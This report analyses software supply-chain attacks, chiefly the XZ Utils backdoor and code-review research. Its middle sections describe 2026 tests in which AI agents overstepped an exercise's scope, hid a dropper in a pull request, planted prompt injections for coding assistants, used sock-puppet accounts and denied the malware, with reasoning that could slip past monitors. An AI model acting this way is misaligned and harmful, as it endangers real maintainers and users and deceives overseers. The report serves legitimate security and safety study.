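Other developers were about to break the attack without knowing about it. On 29 February a contributor called teknoraver proposed that systemd's library load liblzma only when a program needed its compression code, instead of automatically. sshd did not need that code, so it would no longer load liblzma through systemd's library. This was one of several changes meant to reduce how many libraries systemd's library brings into other programs, and the systemd developers merged it on 5 March.

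Adopting the new systemd would have cut the link between liblzma and sshd, but distributions close to a release usually keep the systemd version they have already tested. Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04 might therefore have shipped with the old link, which would explain why Jia Tan was so keen to get the new XZ into both.

Freund believes that the systemd work hurried the attacker. He told Oxide and Friends that the XZ release looked rushed, partly because Jia Tan had added test files shortly before it without any test that used them, though Collin's notes suggest otherwise. But Jia Tan released 5.6.0 five days before teknoraver's proposal, so only earlier discussion could have influenced that release. Cox found two mentions of the idea in late January, but Jia Tan had already added the first suspicious test files on 22 January. The merge on 5 March could have added pressure to publish 5.6.1,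 though Jia Tan also had the Valgrind errors to deal with by then.

### Why the existing checks missed it

Collin had no readable diff of the test files or the altered build script, and Jia Tan no longer needed his approval for either.

The fuzzer and XZ's automated tests checked whether the software compressed and decompressed data correctly, which it did, and they ran on copies without the backdoor. Performance Co-Pilot's tests and Freund's PostgreSQL tests both encountered the payload because they used the packages that users would install.

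Debian and Fedora activated the backdoor by following the normal procedure of packaging the maintainer's tarball. Users of their test branches reported errors within about ten days of the release. But test branches are designed to find software that breaks, so once 5.6.1 had stopped the errors, Fedora's developers had no obvious reason to keep looking.

### How lucky was it?

Schneier writes in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that the discovery was pretty much accidental and came weeks before Debian and Red Hat would have incorporated the code. That timing is about right for Ubuntu 24.04, but Debian's next stable release was more than a year away. Fedora Magazine estimates that discovery two or three months later would have been too late for versions derived from Fedora 40, including future Red Hat Enterprise Linux builds. This estimate assumes that Fedora would have dropped the workaround that was still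 keeping the backdoor out of Fedora 40.

Freund wrote in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024) that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences". He happened to be doing performance work on a server processor with fairly slow cores and its temporary speed boost turned off, which made the bursts of activity longer and easier to see. He had also disabled password logins; otherwise, he might have attributed the processor use to ordinary password checking. He doubts that he would have pursued it without the earlier Valgrind error.

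Running version 5.6.0 also helped Freund. He isn't sure he would have found the backdoor in 5.6.1, which avoided the Valgrind errors and hid the names of the payload's functions. Debian adopted 5.6.1 on 27 March, the day Red Hat says Freund first wrote to its security team.

The attacker's efforts to hide the backdoor caused some of the delay. The payload avoided readable text so that nobody could find revealing words in it. It therefore had to find the functions it needed through a slow, indirect way of comparing names, which it repeated for a large number of names whenever sshd started. Freund thinks that with less concealment the delay would have been too short for him to notice.

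Freund also gives some credit to the protection that makes sshd's function table read-only. It didn't stop the attack, but it forced the attacker to do complicated work early in start-up, which made the backdoor more conspicuous. He had doubted that such partial defences were worth the slowdown, but now values them more.

Public source code did little to expose the backdoor at first. Freund had no reason to look at the test files until sshd behaved strangely, but he could then compare Debian's package, the project's tarball and the repository without asking anyone's permission. If the library had been closed-source, he would probably have had to send his measurements to its maintainer, as Fedora in effect did with the Valgrind errors, and Jia Tan could have answered with another fix.

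Freund is unsure how long the backdoor would have lasted if he had not found it. He doubts it would have been years, but he thinks a later version that ran in a few milliseconds might have gone unnoticed until somebody investigated a break-in.

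## AI agents that tried to get malicious code accepted in 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent spent a day and a half trying, without being asked, to get malware into a small open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given it a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed by compromising a real project on GitHub. It submitted a working bug fix with malware hidden in it and used a second account to vouch for the code. A student from outside the project raised the alarm, and the maintainer rejected the change. AISI has since seen several other models attempt similar attacks in simulations.

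### A hacking exercise with open internet access

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step, often for hours without supervision. AISI tests agents' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a protected piece of data hidden inside. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the July test compared an existing range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

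To measure the most these models could do, AISI gave them the internet access a human attacker would have and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous activity. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, and none tried to break out. They did not need to, because they could already create accounts and send messages on the real internet. AISI had not told them which uses of the internet were forbidden.

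Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine runs, about one in five of that model's total, compared with one run in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using the totals to compare the two models, because AISI's technical report doesn't establish that both were tested under matching conditions. Most of the actions also came from one long attack by a single Mythos 5 agent.

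### A bug fix with malware in it

That agent had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a repository whose name matched a word from the range's fictional theme, which led it to a second developer. This developer's email domain also appeared in a record of addresses that computers in the test had looked up. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent decided that a machine on the range would automatically install the developer's software, a project called myNetwork, so a malicious release would give it access.

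The agent first researched the maintainers and used their commit history to estimate when its target would be online. It then opened a pull request that fixed a crash, as a hypocrite commit might, but also contained a dropper, a small program that downloads and runs other code. The agent wrote the dropper to stay inactive during CI, so passing the automated tests would have been little evidence that the pull request was safe.

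The malicious code was in the change under review, although the dropper would have fetched the rest of the attack from elsewhere. If the maintainer had merged the change, it would have compromised anyone developing the project and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the installer. The agent used three versions of the payload, replacing each one after someone objected to it on the pull request's public thread.

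Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that, in addition to the pull request, the agent sent five file transfers under invented names. Two contained malware, and the others urged the maintainer to merge and release the change. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone had opened them. The agent also posted a bug report with instructions hidden from people reading the page but visible to AI coding assistants. This technique, called prompt injection, was meant to make the assistants run malicious code on the developer's machine. Describing the technical report's main diagram, the programmer Willison (2026) also mentions a fake automated message telling the next AI agent that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged.

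When someone warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, the agent denied it. It edited its earlier posts and rewrote the commit history on its branch. Contributors can rewrite commits this way because they normally control the branch behind a pull request until a maintainer merges it. Anyone who opened the pull request afterwards would have seen a different diff from the one that prompted the warning. The agent also described the malicious code as an accidental leftover from private testing.

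The agent then posted from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes before posting "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification. In the XZ pressure campaign of 2022, the maintainer also heard from several accounts that probably didn't belong to separate people. In this case, AISI's logs proved that the agent was behind both accounts.

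### A student and a security alarm

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, gave the warning. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters interview, he didn't realize he was arguing with an AI agent. When both accounts disagreed with him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and evaluating it with help from Anthropic's Claude. The maintainer then closed the pull request and confirmed that it contained a dropper.

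Accounts differ on who caught the malicious code. AISI's post credits a human maintainer, while The Hacker News credits a bystander who read the diff. Demir's account suggests that reading the code wasn't enough, because two confident strangers could make him doubt his interpretation, and that running it settled the question. His test carried some risk because it briefly let the agent run commands inside his isolated environment, but the agent didn't escape or obtain any credentials.

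AISI discovered the attack separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions as they happened. An agent that reached GitHub through an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

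Agents had more success where no person had to approve their code. In another of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 put malicious package files in its own repositories, and Gooding reports that they ran inside at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's automated service for updating dependencies. AISI found no sign that this compromised GitHub's underlying systems. In a separate test for Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems and stole credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it.

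### Why did the agent attack strangers?

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence in a very hard task. By mistake, AISI also made the task harder when it gave some agents on the new range the instructions for the old one, according to SC Media. Gooding reports that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the wrong instructions ruled out the machine meant to be the way in, so an agent that obeyed them had no legitimate route to the answer.

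This mistake probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs with the correct instructions. Even with an impossible task, the agent could have reported that it was stuck instead of deceiving anyone.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no filters had started attacking real targets. He was more surprised that AISI had set no limits on the network. That criticism is fair, and AISI accepts much of it. In its post, AISI concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It has since begun adding network restrictions and live monitoring. The set-up helps explain how the agent could reach the maintainer, but is less useful for explaining why it lied to him.

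The evidence doesn't support some commentators' suspicion, reported by Out-Law, that the incident was a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models. A government body ran the test and published its own errors, the pull request was public, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this incident and three earlier ones as failures of operational security, but also identifies two problems with the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they act as intended. One is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The other is motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) describes the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty.

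### Did it think the maintainer was real?

The agent had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Its behaviour would be much less worrying if it had good reason to believe this. Järviniemi and five colleagues at AISI investigated this by restarting the attack in a simulation.

During a long task, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some trials they let the agent continue, with another AI model simulating responses from the internet. In others they asked the agent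 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 trials when it resumed the task. The researchers counted preparing an attack as attacking, so not all of these trials ended in a harmful act. When they then added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited attacking, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

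The investigators also examined the models' arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, found in 90% of responses, was that the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Others were that the developer invited contributions, merged his own pull requests within a minute, or had few downloads, though many hobby projects share these features. Another, found in 12% of responses, was that the dates were in 2026, although that was the correct year.

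All 15 kinds of bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

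The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it appears, because the maintainer was real and the investigators were therefore less likely to judge an argument for that conclusion invalid. A fairer test would include some simulated targets, to see whether the model made equally poor arguments that those targets were real. The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions doesn't have this problem, because whatever the model "believed", it could state that the attack would hurt someone and, in the same situation, carry on with it.

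Monitoring agents by reading their reasoning may miss an attack. In one of its separate incidents, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the agent's reasoning made the attack sound legitimate.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would do something similar. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that other AI models simulated every response the agent received, so the agent could not reach a real network or person. AISI again turned off the cyber classifiers. Each scenario gave the agent a hard hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to be available by chance.

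Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra, an OpenAI model, attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when its instructions didn't address internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly forbade it. In some cases, Astra submitted legitimate contributions to build trust before it tried to get malicious code accepted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes a section on these tests.

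AISI then made the simulation more realistic and tested Astra again. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes a typical attack. Astra noticed that a component of the target shared a name with an open-source project, researched the project's maintainer, and wrote malicious code. It then tried to create a GitHub account. Many attempts ended there because it couldn't solve the simulated CAPTCHA. If it got an account, it opened an issue or a pull request, sometimes with an explanation that concealed the payload. In some runs, it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

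Astra sometimes made legitimate contributions before trying to deliver malicious code. Like Jia Tan's early patches, these would have given a reviewer little to object to. An AI model played the maintainer, so the simulations can't show how often a human reviewer would have approved the malicious code. The figures count attempts to deliver it, whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted.

In the improved test, Astra reached that stage in 29% of samples, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had changed the test, so the rise from 12% to 29% doesn't mean that Astra had become more dangerous within a few weeks. On ten scenarios that AISI chose because they provoked the most attacks, Astra reached that stage in 26 of 50 samples. After AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49.

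Clear instructions therefore helped a great deal in both versions. They are also easy to add, and AISI hadn't given the agents any in July. But neither instruction stopped the attacks entirely, and the general one worked less well on the hardest scenarios than the explicit ban on internet use had across the whole earlier set.

Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of the runs on those ten scenarios. The test software answered every question with the same automatic message to proceed to the next step using its best judgement, and Astra treated this reply as permission in 44% of the runs. A person might also read such a message as a yes, but Astra sometimes went ahead after noting in its reasoning that the message was automated and that no human had approved anything.

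The most serious objection to these results is that Astra may have attacked because it knew the scenario was not real. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affected the results in the system card, and their improvements did not remove it. In a later run of the test, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra described its tools' output as fabricated in 89% of samples. The output was fabricated, but Astra's reasons for saying so could be faulty. It once declared a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters.

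AISI answers that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets existed. The attacks were therefore failures to follow instructions, but we can't infer from them how often Astra would attack a real project. The July incident is a reason not to dismiss the simulations altogether, because Mythos 5 had also said that its target was simulated when it was real.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI, by contrast, found that Astra misbehaved more often than Sol. Both results could be correct, because the tests used different scenarios and Astra may have recognized one as a test more readily than the other. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card acknowledging that a lack of observed failures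 does not establish reliability across settings.

### Are newer models safer?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, and the main reason given in its reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
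|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
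| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because the attack was out of scope or would do harm. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties, so a more capable model with its inclinations might have gone further. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 samples.

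Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 behaved far better, but they also suspected much more often that AISI was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of samples. The newer models may have behaved well because they had been trained better, or because they recognized the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's investigators say they can't confidently credit better alignment, and the simulations alone can't settle the question.

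In August, AISI announced that it planned to have METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, review the July incident. In October it was sharing the transcripts with METR, which had not yet reported its findings. Anthropic has a separate agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, that covers Anthropic's own incidents and gives METR access to confidential information from Anthropic's staff. AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of its earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. It has reported no clear indication of such attacks outside testing, although it did not notice the July attack until the agent used Tor.

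## What the cases have in common, and where they differ

The AI agent of July 2026 put its malicious code in a single pull request, where anyone could read it, and review stopped it. In XZ Utils, the code that activated the backdoor was never in a change that a reviewer could open, so more careful reading would not have found it. Whether per-change review works therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer receives. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss flaws even when they are entirely within the diff, though they find far more of them when told to look for security problems.

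### The cases compared

| Case | One change or several? | Visible in a diff? | Could the author approve changes? | How long did it take? | What caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | One, of two lines | Yes, all of it | No, but the intruder edited a copy directly | Less than a day | A nightly comparison with a clean copy, then a reader of the mailing list |
| Linux experiment, 2020 | One small patch at a time, meant to complete a flaw in older code | The patch, but not the older code | No | Five hours to six days for each faulty patch | Maintainers, who didn't always reject the patch because of the planted flaw |
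| PHP, 2021 | One, added twice | Yes, all of it | Yes, with other people's passwords | About four hours for the first copy | Contributors who read the commit after it had gone in |
| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | Several, plus altered release tarballs | Only in part, and **never the trigger** | Yes, from 2022 | 2.4 years from the first patch, five weeks from the first bad release | An engineer investigating unexplained processor use |
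| AI agent, July 2026 | One pull request, with three payloads in turn | Yes, though it would have downloaded more code | No | 34 hours | A bystander who read and ran the code, then the maintainer |

The attackers who got harmful code into a repository all did so without asking for approval. The 2003 intruder edited a copy that nobody was supposed to touch, the PHP attacker logged in as someone else, and Jia Tan earned commit access. The Minnesota researchers and the AI agent needed approval, and maintainers rejected every harmful change they sent. Jia Tan's stray full stop is a partial exception, because Collin copied it to the release branch himself.

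This is encouraging, but five cases are weak evidence, and the table can't include attacks that nobody detected. Kernel maintainers approved the faulty MDIO bus fix, and an attacker could have submitted the same line of code.

Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan had write access from 2022 but doesn't appear to have exploited it in the attack. That is hard to reconcile with the eight malicious commits they count, which Jia Tan added without anyone's approval. They also say the attack lasted 2.6 years, although the dates they give, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are about 2.4 years apart. All eight malicious commits came in the last ten weeks of that period, so anyone looking only for malicious code would have had at most ten weeks to find it.

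The projects' own automated tests did not flag the problem in any of the five cases. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the discovery of the PHP and XZ backdoors, and of those in ProFTPD and vsFTPd, to a combination of manual inspection and chance. Chance mattered most in XZ. The PHP contributors routinely read new commits, which was about the closest any of these cases came to a working safeguard after a change had gone in.

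### Misread, incomplete or missing

Sometimes a reviewer sees the harmful part and misreads it, as McVoy did when he posted the two lines from the 2003 attack and Collin did with the faulty Landlock check. A reviewer may also understand the code but misjudge its author. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies, where participants pointed out that an attacker could plant a well-known type of weakness and pass it off as a mistake.

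Demir also nearly misread the July 2026 attack, when the agent's two accounts made him doubt himself. AISI concedes in its incident report that success and failure were close in several cases, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

A reviewer can also read every line correctly and still approve part of an attack, because the harm arises only in combination with other code. The Minnesota researchers designed their patches to work this way, and the MDIO bus patch did so by accident. In XZ, the ifunc patches were harmless until they had a payload to start. To object, a reviewer would have needed to know about code outside the diff or, with ifunc, code that nobody had committed yet.

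The altered build script in XZ shows a different problem, because the harmful part never reached reviewers. The same was true of the tampered vsFTPd release. XZ's malicious test files are a borderline case, because reviewers could see that the files had been added but had no readable lines to judge. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of 18 industry practitioners at a software security meeting as saying that "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots".

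The cases don't support the stronger claim, made by one participant at the government meeting, that nobody is really looking at open-source code. Readers outside the core team identified the backdoor of 2003 and the malware of 2026, and PHP's contributors caught a bad commit within hours. But they all had the harmful code in front of them. Asking reviewers to pay more attention would reduce misreadings. It would help less with harmful combinations, unless reviewers also read more of the surrounding program, and it would not help with lines they never receive.

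### How often reviewers find a flaw they can see

Researchers have measured misreading by giving many people the same faulty code. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* is one such experiment.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people reviewed a code change online without knowing that the study was about security. Most were working software developers, and 64% reviewed code daily. For 80 of them, the change contained an SQL injection flaw, a well-known problem in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command, so a malicious user can add other commands. The other 66 reviewed a change with a less familiar flaw, in which the program accepted a quantity without checking it properly. Both flaws arise because the program uses input without checking it properly.

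Of the 80 reviewers given the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) given the unfamiliar flaw did. The researchers then told those who had missed a flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. This time, 13 of 28 found the SQL injection and 7 of 52 found the unfamiliar flaw. More than two thirds of the reviewers given the unfamiliar flaw still missed it.

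The code also contained an ordinary bug, which the researchers included to check that participants were making an effort. Just over half found it. Nobody who missed it on the first reading noticed it on the second, apparently because they were then focused on looking for a vulnerability.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether instructions and checklists help reviewers find security problems. They gave 150 people about 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. After a database error, the code logged the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm known for years to be weak. One group got no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. Two more groups got that same instruction and a checklist, which had 22 general items for one group and seven items tailored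 to this code for the other.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference, but the checklists added no statistically significant improvement. This is surprising for the tailored checklist, which covered both flaws. More than half of the people who used it still missed the password in the log.

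In a study by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found 12% of vulnerabilities without an instruction to focus on security and 54% with it, counting both flaws together. The instruction therefore made them about four and a half times as likely to find one. Braz and colleagues report the increase as eightfold, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common.

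The participants' explanations suggest why the instruction helped. Several who hadn't received it said they had focused on other aspects of the code, such as its structure. Three said finding the weak algorithm was not their job, and one of them had assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". The only person who noticed the password unprompted worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs.

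Adding reviewers may help less than telling one reviewer what to look for. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites a warning from earlier work that manual review could be impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several people. If three uninstructed reviewers worked independently, at least one would find the weak algorithm about 51% of the time, compared with 61% for a single reviewer told to look for security problems. For the password in the log, the figures would be 9% and 46%. Three real reviewers would probably do worse than calculated, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

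Maintainers might do better than these volunteers, who were reading unfamiliar code for a project they had no stake in, or worse, because they have a queue of other changes to review. Wu and Lu's catch rates for real kernel patches, roughly 19% to 57%, fall within the range these experiments found, but those rates are less reliable.

### From accidents to attacks

Both experiments used the kinds of flaws that programmers write by accident, so the results apply best to attacks that imitate accidents. Hypocrite commits do this, but the attacker can also choose which flaw to use. An attacker facing the reviewers in the 2021 experiment would have cut the detection rate from 65% to 21%, without hiding anything, by using the unfamiliar input flaw instead of an SQL injection.

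The results apply less well to attacks that add a new function. The PHP attacker and the AI agent added code that did not belong in a typo fix or a crash fix. A reviewer can notice that without knowing much about security, by asking why the code is there. A reviewer has no reason to ask this about an SQL injection, because the database command belongs in the program and the author has only written it carelessly.

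Hiding malicious code can also draw attention to it. Participants at the government meeting observed that people are good at recognizing deliberately obscured code even when they struggle to unscramble it. Jia Tan avoided this problem by putting the payload among XZ's test files, where scrambled data was normal.

Reviewers have also been tested on deliberate backdoors. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), participants spent 15 minutes comparing clean and backdoored versions of the code for two AI models and choosing the ones they preferred. They then had five more minutes to look for suspicious lines. The study had too few participants to give a detection rate, and the paper presents the results only as qualitative evidence. Participants were also given the compromised files, which they would have had to find first in a real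 project.

It is also unclear how long a warning keeps working. Participants in the two larger experiments were warned just before reading a single change, while a maintainer reads changes all year. Some practitioners at the industry meeting said they assume any commit could be malicious. This is sensible but may be hard to maintain through hundreds of harmless patches. Every change in the two larger experiments contained a vulnerability, so those experiments can't show how many sound changes a more suspicious reviewer would reject. Maintainers would care about this because almost every change they receive is submitted in good faith.

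### Adding up small suspicions

A participant at the industry meeting argued that a single commit reveals little about its author's intent, and that the author's full commit history reveals more.

Suppose a contributor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious and makes eight changes, each with some slightly suspicious feature, such as a test file that nobody can read. Suppose also that a malicious contributor is three times as likely as an honest one to make each of these changes. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

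At the start, the odds that the contributor is malicious are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, each change multiplies the odds by three. After one change they are 3 to 9,999, or about 0.03%. For every attacker who sent such a change, more than 3,000 honest people would have sent one too, so a reviewer would be right to accept it if nothing else were wrong. If the eight changes are independent pieces of evidence, the odds after all of them are 3⁸, or 6,561, to 9,999:

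6,561 ÷ (6,561 + 9,999) ≈ 40%

A reviewer who judged each of the eight changes alone would see a 0.03% risk each time and approve them all. Considering the changes together would give the reviewer good reason to investigate, although the contributor would still probably be honest.

But the changes are unlikely to be independent. Most of the malicious commits in XZ added or replaced binary test files. An honest contributor who had taken charge of the tests might also have made several such commits, so a reviewer would learn little from the ones after the first. If the first change multiplies the odds by three and each later one by only 1.5, the probability after eight changes is about 0.5% instead of 40%. If the later changes add no information, it stays at 0.03%.

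A patient attacker can also build up trust. Jia Tan made roughly 680 commits that Collin didn't count as malicious. Suppose a reviewer treated each one as slightly reassuring, 0.99 times as likely to come from a malicious contributor as from an honest one. Together, the commits would lower the 40% to about 0.07%. The reviewer would be wrong to count them as reassuring at all, because an attacker who wants to become a maintainer has every reason to send good patches. Tools that combine evidence across changes face the same problem.

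Pooling by author also requires knowing who the author is, and one attacker may divide the work among several accounts. The ifunc patches came from the Hans Jansen account, so they would not have counted against Jia Tan unless somebody had already connected the two. An account's history may also combine the work of several agents. In AISI's July test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

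Even perfect knowledge of the author would not help a reviewer catch a hypocrite commit, because honest strangers wrote the rest of the flaw, perhaps years earlier. The attacker might have submitted only one small, useful fix. If the diff would look the same whether an attacker or an honest contributor had sent it, it doesn't change the odds that the sender is malicious, and neither would any number of similar fixes.

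The altered build script in XZ was not in any diff, so reviewing the commits could not have revealed it. Someone who had studied all of Jia Tan's commits together might have become suspicious of the test files, but they would still have had to open the release tarball to find the code that unpacked them.

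## Checks that look beyond the single change

Reviewers can misread harmful code, approve a harmless part of a harmful combination, or never receive the harmful code, and a check that helps with one problem may not help with the others. Automated tests of program behavior can catch some backdoors that reviewers misread. Anyone who compared XZ's release tarball with its repository and investigated the differences could have found the altered build script on the day of the release, but a digital signature or a reproducible build would have confirmed that the backdoored release was genuine. Tools that look for unusual contributors mostly flag honest people, and rules that require a second person's approval are hard to follow in a project with one or two maintainers.

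### Comparing the release with the repository

The people who packaged the XZ tarball had a better chance of detecting the attack than someone who only read the commits. The podcast Open Source Security (2025) called the attack nearly impossible to detect, which is close to the truth for someone who only read the commits. One packager told Debian's developer list (March 2024) that they typically compared each tarball with the matching version in the repository. They had assumed that other packagers had tools for this, and had just learned that not everyone did it.

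This comparison can reveal code that never reached reviewers, but it also finds many innocent differences. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, considers such differences a feature because users then don't need the tools that generate the extra files (cited in Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*). The blog post *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* calls checking these files by hand across a whole distribution hard and boring, and argues that people should spend the time on the repository's source code instead.

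A packager can also delete the generated files and regenerate them. A poster on the Debian list argued that either method would have stopped the XZ backdoor, since comparing the altered file would have revealed it and regenerating the file would have removed it. Regeneration would have worked only if the packager replaced the altered file itself, build-to-host.m4. The build script is generated from that file, so regenerating only the script would have put the trigger into the new copy.

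Distributions can avoid tampered release tarballs by building from the repository. This would have kept the backdoor out of users' XZ library, although it would not have revealed the attack. In 2024 Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that a code-hosting site generates automatically from the repository. The researchers couldn't tell where the code came from for nine packages, and the rest used separately uploaded tarballs or other channels. Some projects, such as the mail server Postfix, had no public repository to build from.

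The maintainers of NixOS, another Linux distribution, usually build from the repository, but they made an exception for XZ. They needed a tool called Autoconf to generate XZ's build script, but they couldn't build Autoconf without XZ. The ready-made script in the tarball avoided this circular dependency, so NixOS distributed the malicious version. The backdoor did nothing there because it installed itself only in Debian and RPM package builds.

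On Debian's list, Vincent Bernat objected that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the trigger there as well. Another developer replied that closing the gap between the release tarball and the repository might still help, because more developers now build and test from the repository. Both are probably right. The attacker would have adapted, but the altered lines would then have had a diff, a date and an author. Reviewers could have seen them and asked why XZ's copy of the file differed from Gnulib's, though they might still have misread the lines.

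### Reproducible builds and signed records

Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same steps from the same source gets identical files. If a distribution's copy then differs from everyone else's, someone may have tampered with it on the build machine or on its way to users.

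According to Malka, XZ builds reproducibly, but that would have given false reassurance here. Two honest people who built the Debian package from Jia Tan's tarball under the same conditions should have got the same backdoored library. As Lins and colleagues point out, reproducibility doesn't help when the source is already compromised.

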